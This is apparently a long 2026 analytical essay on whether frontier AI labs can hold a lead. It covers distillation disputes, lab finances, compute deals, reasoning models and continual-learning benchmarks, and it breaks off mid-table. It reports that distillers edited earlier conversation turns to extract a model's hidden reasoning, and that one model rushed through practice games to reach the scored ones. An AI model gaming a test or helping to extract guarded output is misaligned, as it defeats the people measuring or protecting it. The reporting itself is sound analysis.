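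The same month, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader claim in a joint advisory on distillation (2026), calling the technique the core of these labs' development strategy. The agencies infer this largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak support because heavy use of Claude doesn't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it. The advisory is also imprecise about dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1 and can only have contributed to later versions.

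In July the Chinese Ministry of Commerce rejected the distillation accusations in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that they lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also cited the very short interval between American and Chinese releases as a sign of Chinese ability. Successful distillation would also produce a short interval, so this evidence doesn't help either side much.

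The ministry was responding to a dispute over Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in mid-July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that since Fable had come out on July 1, Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

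Xia is right that 15 days is too short to build such a model from scratch, but it may be long enough to fine-tune one that was nearly ready. Anthropic had also first released Fable in June, before US export controls interrupted access to it. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers saw no public evidence of distillation, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

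In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) covered an earlier accusation for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by publication. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely adopted industry technique. Anthropic agrees that distillation is ordinary but objects to the fake accounts and the lack of permission. Three months after the article, Anthropic accused SenseTime too, saying it had trained on Claude transcripts bought from resellers.

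Anthropic sells the model in question and advocates tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it is not a neutral source. But its account of the traffic is detailed, and the agencies describe similar campaigns against OpenAI, Google and xAI. Chinese labs probably train on American models' answers on a large scale, though nobody has shown publicly how many months of progress they gain.

### Technical and legal defences

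Anthropic first used software to look for suspicious patterns across accounts, checked new customers more strictly, and shared information with other labs and cloud companies. It has since made Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Preserved thinking, a feature introduced with Fable 5.1, prevents new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which attackers had done to make the model reveal its reasoning. Anthropic can also require suspicious customers to prove their identity.

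In October, Anthropic said its measures had cut the reasoning text that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The company said the false alarm rate was below 0.1%, but acknowledged lost revenue, engineering costs and some disruption for legitimate users.

Even that large a reduction may not be enough. If a campaign the size of Alibaba's shrank by 99%, it would still yield about 1.5 million exchanges, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. The remaining exchanges might be of poorer quality, and a lab aiming at many skills would need more of them. But Anthropic says it found significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than these labs had collected.

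Attackers can also switch models. When safeguards hindered its attempts to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills, Zhipu gave up and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model. One lab's defences therefore protect its own advantage better than they protect the American lead as a whole. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the stolen data is less useful. Attackers might not notice the change, which would make it harder for them to know when to switch, but customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers without knowing it.

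Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that any measure short of a general ban will work against distillation. A grey market already sells Claude to Chinese students, professors and programmers at discounts of as much as 70 to 90%. The resellers save money by using up free trial credits and splitting subscriptions, and they can sell records of their customers' conversations to AI labs. Distillation data is partly a by-product of sales to these customers, so closing the labs' own accounts doesn't stop the supply.

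The law has changed less than the software. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that existing American laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably not enough against campaigns of this size. In April two members of Congress introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the key technical features of closed American models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would have the government assess such attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. A House committee approved the bill that month, but in mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

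By October, the government had also not put the accused labs on its main trade blacklist over distillation. Uren notes that in June it had held back from listing more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

The US government has been more willing to restrict chips. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed it in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule doesn't prevent anyone from collecting Claude's answers, but a lab needs chips to train on them. If the rule works, it will widen the compute gap that distillation helps to narrow.

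### The "no moat" memo

The idea that nobody can keep a lead in AI is older than these disputes. In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat is a business advantage that competitors can't easily overcome. Two months earlier, the weights of LLaMA, a Meta model meant for researchers, had leaked online. Outsiders soon adapted it for a few hundred dollars, in some cases by training it on answers from OpenAI's models.

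The engineer argued that open models were closing the gap quickly, and that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. The engineer therefore thought Google should work with the open community instead of competing with it.

The memo was right that the big labs couldn't keep their methods to themselves, and its title still describes their position relative to each other well. It was too optimistic about open models, which Epoch AI describes as trailing the frontier by a roughly constant lag. Customers also still spend far more on closed models, at much higher prices. That doesn't quite refute the memo's prediction about payment, since the free models have generally not been as good as the best closed ones.

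The engineer also expected the challenge to come from many people making cheap improvements to small models, but the strongest open models now come from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which pay for their own large training runs. These companies can stop giving away the results, and Alibaba already keeps its best models closed. In July 2024, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published the essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next model closed, with open versions to follow "eventually".

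## What it costs to stay at the frontier

If rivals catch up within months, a lab has only those months to earn back what it spent on a model. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated in *Can AI companies become profitable?* whether OpenAI did this with GPT-5, its main model from August 7 to December 11, 2025. They published their estimates in January and revised them in March, raising the inference costs and lowering the marketing costs.

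### Four months of GPT-5

The available figures cover OpenAI as a whole, so Sevilla and colleagues counted everything it sold in those 127 days, including access to older models.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.1 billion |
| Inference and related computing | −$4.3 billion |
| **Gross profit** | **$1.8 billion** |
| Staff, excluding research | −$1.2 billion |
| Sales and marketing | −$0.5 billion |
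| Legal, offices and administration | −$0.2 billion |
| **Result before research** | **−$0.1 billion** |

OpenAI took in roughly $6 billion and spent $4 billion on inference, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. Its margin was about 30%, compared with 60–80% for a typical software company. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under an old agreement. Sevilla and colleagues exclude this payment because it divides the proceeds between two companies and has little to do with the cost of running a model.

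Research is a separate and larger expense. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on it in 2025, but it's hard to say how much of that went to GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues therefore looked at the four months between the release of o3, the previous reasoning model, and the launch of GPT-5, when OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research.

A model's payback time is its research cost divided by its monthly gross profit:

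payback time = $5 billion / $0.5 billion per month = 10 months

GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for only four. The less rounded figures, with research at $5.3 billion, make the payback time about a year.

### Does each model pay for itself?

Sevilla and colleagues summarise how Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, respond to this kind of arithmetic. Like Dwarkesh Patel, the two treat each model as a separate business. In their view, each model covers the cost of its own research, and the company's losses come from developing the next one. Suppose Alder, the imaginary lab, spends $1 billion developing a model that earns $2 billion in gross profit the following year, while Alder spends $5 billion on the next model. Alder reports a $3 billion loss that year, even though the old model earned twice what it cost to develop.

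GPT-5 did not meet this standard on the estimates above, but the result depends on which research counts. Including work on earlier reasoning models, which probably helped GPT-5, would lengthen the payback time. Some of the $5 billion will also have helped later models, and charging that share to them would shorten it. Sevilla and colleagues also looked at a longer period that included GPT-5.2, the next model. By the end of February 2026, OpenAI had made about $4 billion in gross profit on the whole series, after spending more than $7 billion on research. They thought three more months of sales might close the gap.

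OpenAI also spent 40–50% of its inference compute on free users. Without them, and with the same revenue, its gross profit would have been about $3.7 billion and the payback time about six months, which is still longer than four months. But OpenAI finds many of its paying customers among its free users.

Anthropic has since passed a harder test than the one Altman and Amodei propose. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue covered all its current costs, including research on unreleased models, and left an operating profit of $974 million. Lorica (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO* that the company earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The figure fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, when the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute.

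Despite these profits, Anthropic can't stop developing new models. According to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A model that needed ten months to pay for itself would have lost most of its customers by then. Revenue keeps growing, so many of those customers evidently move to Anthropic's next model, but the company has to release one to keep them.

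### The accounts in late 2026

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss, including stock pay | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, without stock pay | 15% | −109% |

Anthropic reported a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million in an amended prospectus published on November 2. It attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

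OpenAI gave its figures to investors privately. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of stock pay. Adding the stock pay gives the $13.5 billion in the table, which is probably how Pejic arrived at a loss 24 times Anthropic's.

The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than it looks. Anthropic counts the full amount that cloud companies charge for its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, 2026). The difference in their costs is harder to attribute to accounting.

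*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annual revenue run rate at about $50 billion, after telling investors $70 billion a month earlier. The lower figure fits the quarter's revenue much better. At a $70 billion run rate, September would have brought in $5.8 billion of the quarter's $10 billion, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together, less than OpenAI earned in an average two months of the spring. With steady growth through the quarter, September's revenue would have been about $3.8 billion, or $45 billion a year, so even $50 billion is slightly high.

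Both companies are also under pressure to charge less. OpenAI regained momentum partly through aggressive price cuts (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Anthropic's price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). In March, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* predicted that labs would have to raise prices as they prepared to go public, but competition seems to have outweighed that pressure so far.

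Anthropic's listing in November raised $107 billion, including a private sale of shares, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027 and is raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Much of this money will go to computing. By November Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion over up to two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that $213.8 billion of this is conditional or can be cancelled, and that only about $46 billion of the longer-term commitments falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceX, which would add around $35 billion if it kept all of it for that year. The total is about $80 billion, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing to pay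 next year's bills, though not nearly as fast as it has recently.

The later years require more revenue. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks it will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup the spending. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes fixed payments for years to come, while its customers can leave at any time.

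The four largest cloud companies spend far more. According to Evans's figures, they invested more than $200 billion in infrastructure in 2024 and about $400 billion in 2025, and by February they had announced at least $650 billion for 2026. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, they can pay for much of this from their existing businesses.

### Compute as an advantage

If a company could win simply by having more chips, Google would be the most likely one. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, so it doesn't depend on Nvidia for all its hardware or pay Nvidia's profit margin on every chip. Pejic expects the TPUs and Google's cloud business to let the company keep increasing its spending on better models.

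But Google also sells this advantage to a rival. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud, and Parekh found that Anthropic's draft prospectus lists more than $160 billion for TPUs bought through the chip company Broadcom. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it gains from Anthropic's success as well as from the sales. If Google refused to sell, Anthropic could still buy from Amazon or Microsoft, though perhaps not as much or as soon.

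Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers could put their own computing needs first and could learn about its plans from its orders, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The company has built software that moves work between four makes of chip, and it is now arranging its own data centers, with rent totaling $125 billion over five-year leases.

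These data centers will take time, and in the meantime Anthropic rents from SpaceX, which owns another competing lab. The terms have changed since the companies first agreed them:

- In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees at the start. Either company could leave with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing covered in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).
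- By October, the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The total could reach $120.5 billion. Neither company can give notice until an initial period ends, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, take these terms from Anthropic's own prospectus.

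SpaceX could therefore take back some of the capacity by early April 2027 and the rest by the end of May. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term. This is awkward for a lab trying to build a lasting lead, since a rival could take away a large part of its computing power with three months' notice.

Even Google has run short of computing capacity, and it agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips. 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026) relays these terms from Reuters and SpaceX's filing. The payments total about $30 billion, or roughly $8,400 per chip per month. Anthropic's original deal covered about 325,000 chips at about $3,800 per chip per month. Google may be paying more because its chips are newer, but a higher price is also what one would expect in a shortage. SpaceX told regulators in June that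 it could easily find other customers if Anthropic left.

SpaceX had spare capacity because it struggled to use what it had. Its first large data center, Colossus 1, contained several types of chip that did not work well together. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that there were also delays in connecting it to SpaceX's other sites. SpaceX moved the training of its Grok models elsewhere. It was also losing researchers. By mid-May its pretraining team had fewer than five people, down from more than 20 a year earlier.

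The chips became more valuable when Anthropic used them than when SpaceX did. In the third quarter, a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the same months, so most of that probably went to SpaceX. SpaceX then reported its first profit as a public company, while its own lab fell further behind.

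Compute is scarce enough that its owners can charge a lot for it. But they keep renting it out, so a well-funded rival can usually get some. A company would gain a larger lead if it kept its chips for itself and had researchers who could use them all, but it would give up the rental income.

### Why close rivals keep spending

OpenAI's research budget went partly toward keeping customers it would otherwise have lost. Spending $5 billion to earn $2 billion looks irrational if the alternative is to spend and earn nothing, but OpenAI's alternative was to keep selling its older models while rivals released better ones. Even with this spending, Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months.

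Economists call a version of this the escape-competition effect. Philippe Aghion and four co-authors set it out in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). In their model, two firms in an industry are either level or one step apart. A firm that is ahead earns a profit of π₁ per period, level firms earn π₀ each, and a firm that is behind earns nothing. Research raises a firm's chance of moving one step ahead. The follower may also catch up without doing any research, by copying, at a rate *h*. If the firms care as much about future profits as present ones, each of two level firms chooses this much research:

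research = −*h* + √(*h*² + 2(π₁ − π₀))

How much research a lab does depends on how much more it would earn by leading than by being level with its rival, so lower profits for level labs can lead to more spending. Suppose the leader would earn 10 and there is no copying. If two level labs avoid undercutting each other, they earn 5 each, and each chooses 3.2 units of research. If a price war reduces their profits to 1 each, each chooses 4.2 units, about a third more, because taking the lead would now raise its profits by 9 instead of 5.

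Copying has the opposite effect. With *h* at 2, labs in the price war choose only 2.7 units, because a lead would not last as long. Distillation and staff moves let rivals catch up, so they should make the race somewhat less intense, even as they keep it close.

The model may also explain why some companies give up. A follower that catches up by one step only draws level with the leader, which brings little profit if competition between level firms is fierce. Microsoft and Amazon, which are content to let others lead, may have made roughly this calculation. SpaceX can earn more by renting chips to the leaders than it could expect to earn by catching up with them.

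Aghion and his co-authors tested their theory on British companies between 1973 and 1994, using patents to measure innovation. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and fell beyond it, and the relationship was steeper in industries where firms were technologically close. Frontier AI today is an extreme case, and the model leaves out two things that matter in it. In the model, no firm can ever be more than one step ahead, which rules out a lasting lead, and no firm ever runs out of money.

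### The comparison with chip factories

Evans compares the AI race to the airliner and computer chip industries, where companies dropped out as they ran out of money. Neither industry has network effects, but each generation of the product costs more to develop than the last. Dozens of companies once competed at the cutting edge. Now Boeing and Airbus make most large airliners, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips. Evans cites Rock's law, an old rule of thumb that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles every four years.

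Suppose the frontier labs together earn $60 billion a year in gross profit, and each must spend $20 billion a year on research to stay at the frontier. The market can then support three labs. If gross profit doubles to $120 billion but the necessary research spending triples to $60 billion per lab, the market can support only two.

AI costs are rising faster than the cost of chip factories ever did. The cost of a chip factory doubled every four years, or grew by about 19% a year, while Anthropic's spending on compute has roughly quadrupled each year. But much of that spending is on inference, which grows with sales and doesn't have to be paid for before there are customers. Anthropic's revenue also grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. As long as revenue grows at least as fast as research costs, rising costs don't have to reduce the number of labs.

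Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly, whereas a chip factory can keep earning for years after a better one opens. A follower can also learn a lot from a model's answers, while buying a factory's chips doesn't let anyone copy the factory. And AI labs can rent the equipment they need, sometimes from each other. These differences make it easier to stay in the AI race than in the race to make chips, at least for a company with money.

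The need for capital may be what keeps competitors out. In May 2025 Evans called access to capital the labs' only moat (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital*). He pointed to DeepSeek, which had built a competitive model with about $1.6 billion. By early 2026 he thought competing at the frontier would probably take a couple of hundred billion dollars a year in infrastructure. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the cost of entry has risen quickly.

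Even if only a few labs survived, they might not be very profitable. Evans notes that some of them would use their models mainly to support other businesses, and might sell access at little more than cost. He adds that TSMC's near-monopoly gives it little power over the companies that write software for its chips. A single surviving lab could be in a similar position if its customers didn't care which model was behind the products they used.

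### Could the cost exhaust the rivals?

OpenAI's adjusted operating losses in the second and third quarters of 2026 totaled $21 billion. Uber, which Sevilla and colleagues use as an example of a company that lost money for years before it succeeded, accumulated a $32.5 billion deficit over 14 years. OpenAI had recently completed the first $11 billion of its new funding round, about what it lost per quarter, although operating losses differ from cash spent.

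OpenAI's prospects depend mostly on how fast its revenue grows. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue rose by nearly 50% and its adjusted costs by about 24%. If both continued at those rates, OpenAI would break even in the third quarter of 2027, after losing about another $27 billion. Investors could probably cover that. If revenue growth slowed to 24% a quarter, the losses would keep growing, and OpenAI would have to cut its research or find much more money. Pejic thinks the company may struggle to raise that money, because selling shares at a lower valuation would bring in relatively little and damage confidence in it.

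Anthropic is in much less danger. It had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its listing. By Mowshowitz's figures, it had reached the frontier at a net cost of about $10 billion, out of $141 billion raised. Its weakness is its many fixed commitments, which would be hard to pay if customers left for a better or cheaper model.

Neither company can expect Google to run out of money first, because Google pays for its AI work out of a profitable search and advertising business. Google could try to drain Anthropic's funds by selling Gemini at a loss, but that would hurt one of its largest cloud customers and reduce the value of its own stake in the company. Amazon and Microsoft have similar reasons to keep the independent labs in business.

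If OpenAI failed, its researchers and computing capacity would become available to the remaining labs, as SpaceX's chips already are. There would be fewer competitors, but each would be stronger. Two closely matched labs have as much reason to spend as five, because either could still lose most of its customers to the other within a few months.

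## New classes of model

If rivals can raise as much money and rent as many chips, a lab can't get far ahead just by training a bigger version of the same kind of model. A different kind of model might do better. Sevilla and colleagues mention an algorithmic "secret sauce" as one way a lab could pull ahead. For the lead to last, the new kind of model would have to meet three conditions:

- The gain is large enough that rivals can't make up for it with lower prices.
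- Rivals can't get the same gain by putting more compute into the older kind of model.
- The method stays hard to copy once everyone knows that it works.

Suppose Alder's new kind of model scores 10 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Birch could gain the same 10 points by doubling the size of its next training run, Alder's invention would save money, but Birch could still catch up. If Birch could copy the method in four months, Alder would be four months ahead.

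### Reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, so there is now a full record of what happened to its advantage. The training starts with an ordinary pretrained model, which can already write out the steps of a solution, though not very reliably. It then repeats a cycle:

1. The model receives a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a competition question in mathematics or a piece of code that has to pass certain tests.
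2. It writes several attempts, each with its working and a final answer.
3. A checking program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write attempts like the successful ones.

DeepSeek's version of the last step compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

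If a model gets two of eight attempts right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the update reinforces each success three times as strongly as it discourages each failure. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from them. Labs therefore need problems that their model solves sometimes but not always.

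The model can learn to reason without being shown how. It reaches the right answer more often when it checks a step or abandons a dead end, so the training makes those habits more common. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without first giving it any worked examples, and its score on the AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Longer thinking helps partly because a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token. By writing thousands of tokens before it answers, it can do much more calculation and build on its earlier results. It can also catch its own mistakes. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will get all 20 right only 36% of the time. If it rechecks every step and corrects four out of five mistakes, each step is right 99% of the time and the whole solution is right 82% of the time.

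### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version on September 12, 2024. It reported that o1 solved 74% of AIME problems on the first try, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, its main model at the time. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

This slowed DeepSeek very little. It previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later, on November 20. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, with the weights and a paper explaining the training. R1's AIME score was just above the 79.2% that DeepSeek measured for the December version of o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took roughly a tenth of o1's training compute.

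Other labs followed within weeks. Epoch AI gives these scores on its index, with two OpenAI models that don't reason at length for comparison:

| Date | Model | Company | Reasoning model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 20, 2024 | GPT-4o (new version) | OpenAI | No | 129.3 |
| January 31, 2025 | o3-mini | OpenAI | Yes | 141.4 |
| February 19, 2025 | Grok-3 mini | xAI | Yes | 141.1 |
| February 24, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Yes | 141.8 |
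| April 14, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | No | 137.5 |
| April 16, 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | Yes | 147.1 |

Reasoning models brought a large gain. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3 two days apart, and o3 scored almost 10 points higher, about seven months of progress at the usual rate. Before reasoning models, the best score rose only 6.5 points in the eighteen months between GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro of September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

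Rivals also couldn't easily have matched the gain with more compute. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, which answered without reasoning at length. It solved 37% of AIME problems, while the reasoning model o3-mini solved 87%. The gap was smaller on tests of general knowledge, so more compute was a better substitute for reasoning in some kinds of work than in others.

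But the method was easy to copy. Three companies had reasoning models within a point of one another by late February 2025, and Google took first place from o1 in March. Anthropic released its model only five weeks after DeepSeek's paper, so it had probably worked out most of the method on its own. The basic idea takes a few sentences to explain, and every large lab already had a good pretrained model and plenty of problems with known answers.

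To escape the race, a lab would need a method that depends on something rivals can't obtain even when they know the recipe.

### How a model could keep learning

Experience with customers might be that missing ingredient. Evans raises the network effect in *How will OpenAI compete?*, and Sevilla and colleagues think continual learning could make it harder for customers to switch between labs.

Ordinary models stop learning when their training ends. A model can use anything in the current conversation, but its weights stay the same, so a customer's correction on Monday has no effect on a new conversation on Tuesday. Many AI products already work around this by having the model write notes and read them in later conversations.

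A lab could also change the weights. It could add a small set of extra weights for each customer, called a low-rank adaptation, and leave the main model alone. A typical block of weights is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. A low-rank adaptation represents the change to that grid as the product of two thin grids, for example 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together contain 65,536 numbers. Storing these for every customer takes much less space than storing a separate copy of the model for each. Alternatively, the lab could update the main weights, so that all customers benefit from what the model learned from each of them.

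Changing a model's weights to teach it a new skill can erase old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model with only two weights, *u* and *v*, might have an old skill that works when *u* + *v* = 10, and have learned *u* = 5 and *v* = 5. A new skill works when *u* = 8. Training on the new skill alone moves *u* to 8 and leaves *v* at 5, so the total is 13 and the old skill no longer works. Both skills would work with *u* = 8 and *v* = 2, but nothing in the new training data moves *v* to 2.

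Rehearsal solves this by mixing old examples into the new training. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that saves a model's experiences from real use and trains on them repeatedly, while customers keep using the model through an ordinary chat interface. It also cites a finding by Luo and colleagues that forgetting gets worse as language models get bigger, which would be a problem for the frontier labs.

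Models also forget less when they train on their own answers, according to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey that draws on work by Shenfeld and colleagues. Those answers already have a fairly high probability under the model, so making the best ones a little more likely changes the weights less than imitating someone else's text. One method the survey covers, TTRL, doesn't need a known correct answer. The model answers a question many times, and the training rewards its most common answer. This fails when the most common answer is wrong.

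Reasoning models already learn from their own attempts, so every frontier lab has experience with this kind of training. That shared experience makes continual learning more likely to arrive soon, but it also reduces the chance that only one lab will have it.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build systems that learn continuously. In an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind their algorithm, continual backpropagation, which occasionally resets a few rarely used parts of the network. The best-known results, from 2024, showed that this keeps a network able to learn new things. That is a different problem from remembering old ones, so Sutton's confidence goes beyond that evidence.

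### Testing whether AI learns from practice

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test of whether models get better at an unfamiliar task with practice. A model repeatedly plays the first five days of Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it, and it consists mostly of cards, so difficulty interpreting images isn't a great handicap. Each playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

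The model can achieve up to 21 objectives, but has to work out what they are. It usually plays ten times. The first eight are practice, and its score is the better of the last two. Whenever its record of play reaches 250,000 tokens (more for Anthropic's Fable models), the software compresses it into a summary, so the model needs to write good notes to remember details.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results on July 1. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs, and all completed far fewer objectives than an expert's 20.

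The models kept making the same tactical mistakes. Damage in the game, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and lasts 15 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 per round and lasted fewer than 8, not much better than the 5.3 rounds of random play.

The models also experimented very little. Players choose a deck before each playthrough, and the best decks can score about twice as much as the worst. Although there were 32 broad types of deck, each model used a single type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some never tried another. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended some practice playthroughs as fast as it could to get to the ones that counted.

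A strategy guide from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed guide, which helped more, so some of the models' apparent weakness in July was due to the first guide.

A model can score high without learning if it was already good at the game. So Epoch AI also runs each model with only two playthroughs and no practice, and subtracts that score from the ten-playthrough score. A model that achieves 12 objectives either way has a learning score of zero. In July, learning scores were around zero or negative.

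The difference between scoring well and learning became important when Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts. The model had discovered how to use one overpowered card to avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card in September because the test was meant to measure more than whether a model could find one trick.

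By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other frontier models had gained 2 or 3. More recently, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identified Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, so July's finding no longer holds.

The human comparison comes from 13 people who played under similar conditions. Epoch AI measured their learning against their first two playthroughs, which the players knew wouldn't count. This may exaggerate how much they learned, so the models could be even closer to human learning than the results suggest.

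Models have made similar progress on other unfamiliar games. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. GPT-6 Astra later achieved a near-perfect score using OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. On the levels it completed, Astra needed 52% fewer moves than the typical human. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation that it invented as it played.

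In these tests, models learned without changing their weights. Generality Labs, which audited EBR-bench in July, concluded that a model could plausibly learn in it only through notes and compressed summaries. The three models that Ou identifies come from rivals Google and Anthropic, so neither company has gained a clear lead from this ability.

### Switching costs and network effects

Continual learning could help a lab in two ways. A model that learns how one customer works becomes harder for that customer to leave, while one that learns from all its customers also becomes better for new ones. Evans makes this distinction when he calls memory "stickiness" rather than a network effect.

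How hard it would be for a rival to catch up depends on where the model stores what it learns:

| Where the lessons are | Who benefits | How a rival could get them |
|---|---|---|
| Written notes | The customer | Ask the customer for the notes |
| Extra weights for one customer | The customer | Learn again from the same customer |
| The main weights | All customers | Distil the improved model |

Notes seem to be the easiest to move. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent running on the French lab Mistral's model Mistral Large tackled 97 tasks four times each, with its weights frozen. These were its results with different kinds of notes:

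| Notes available to Mistral Large | Average success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 13 | 3 |
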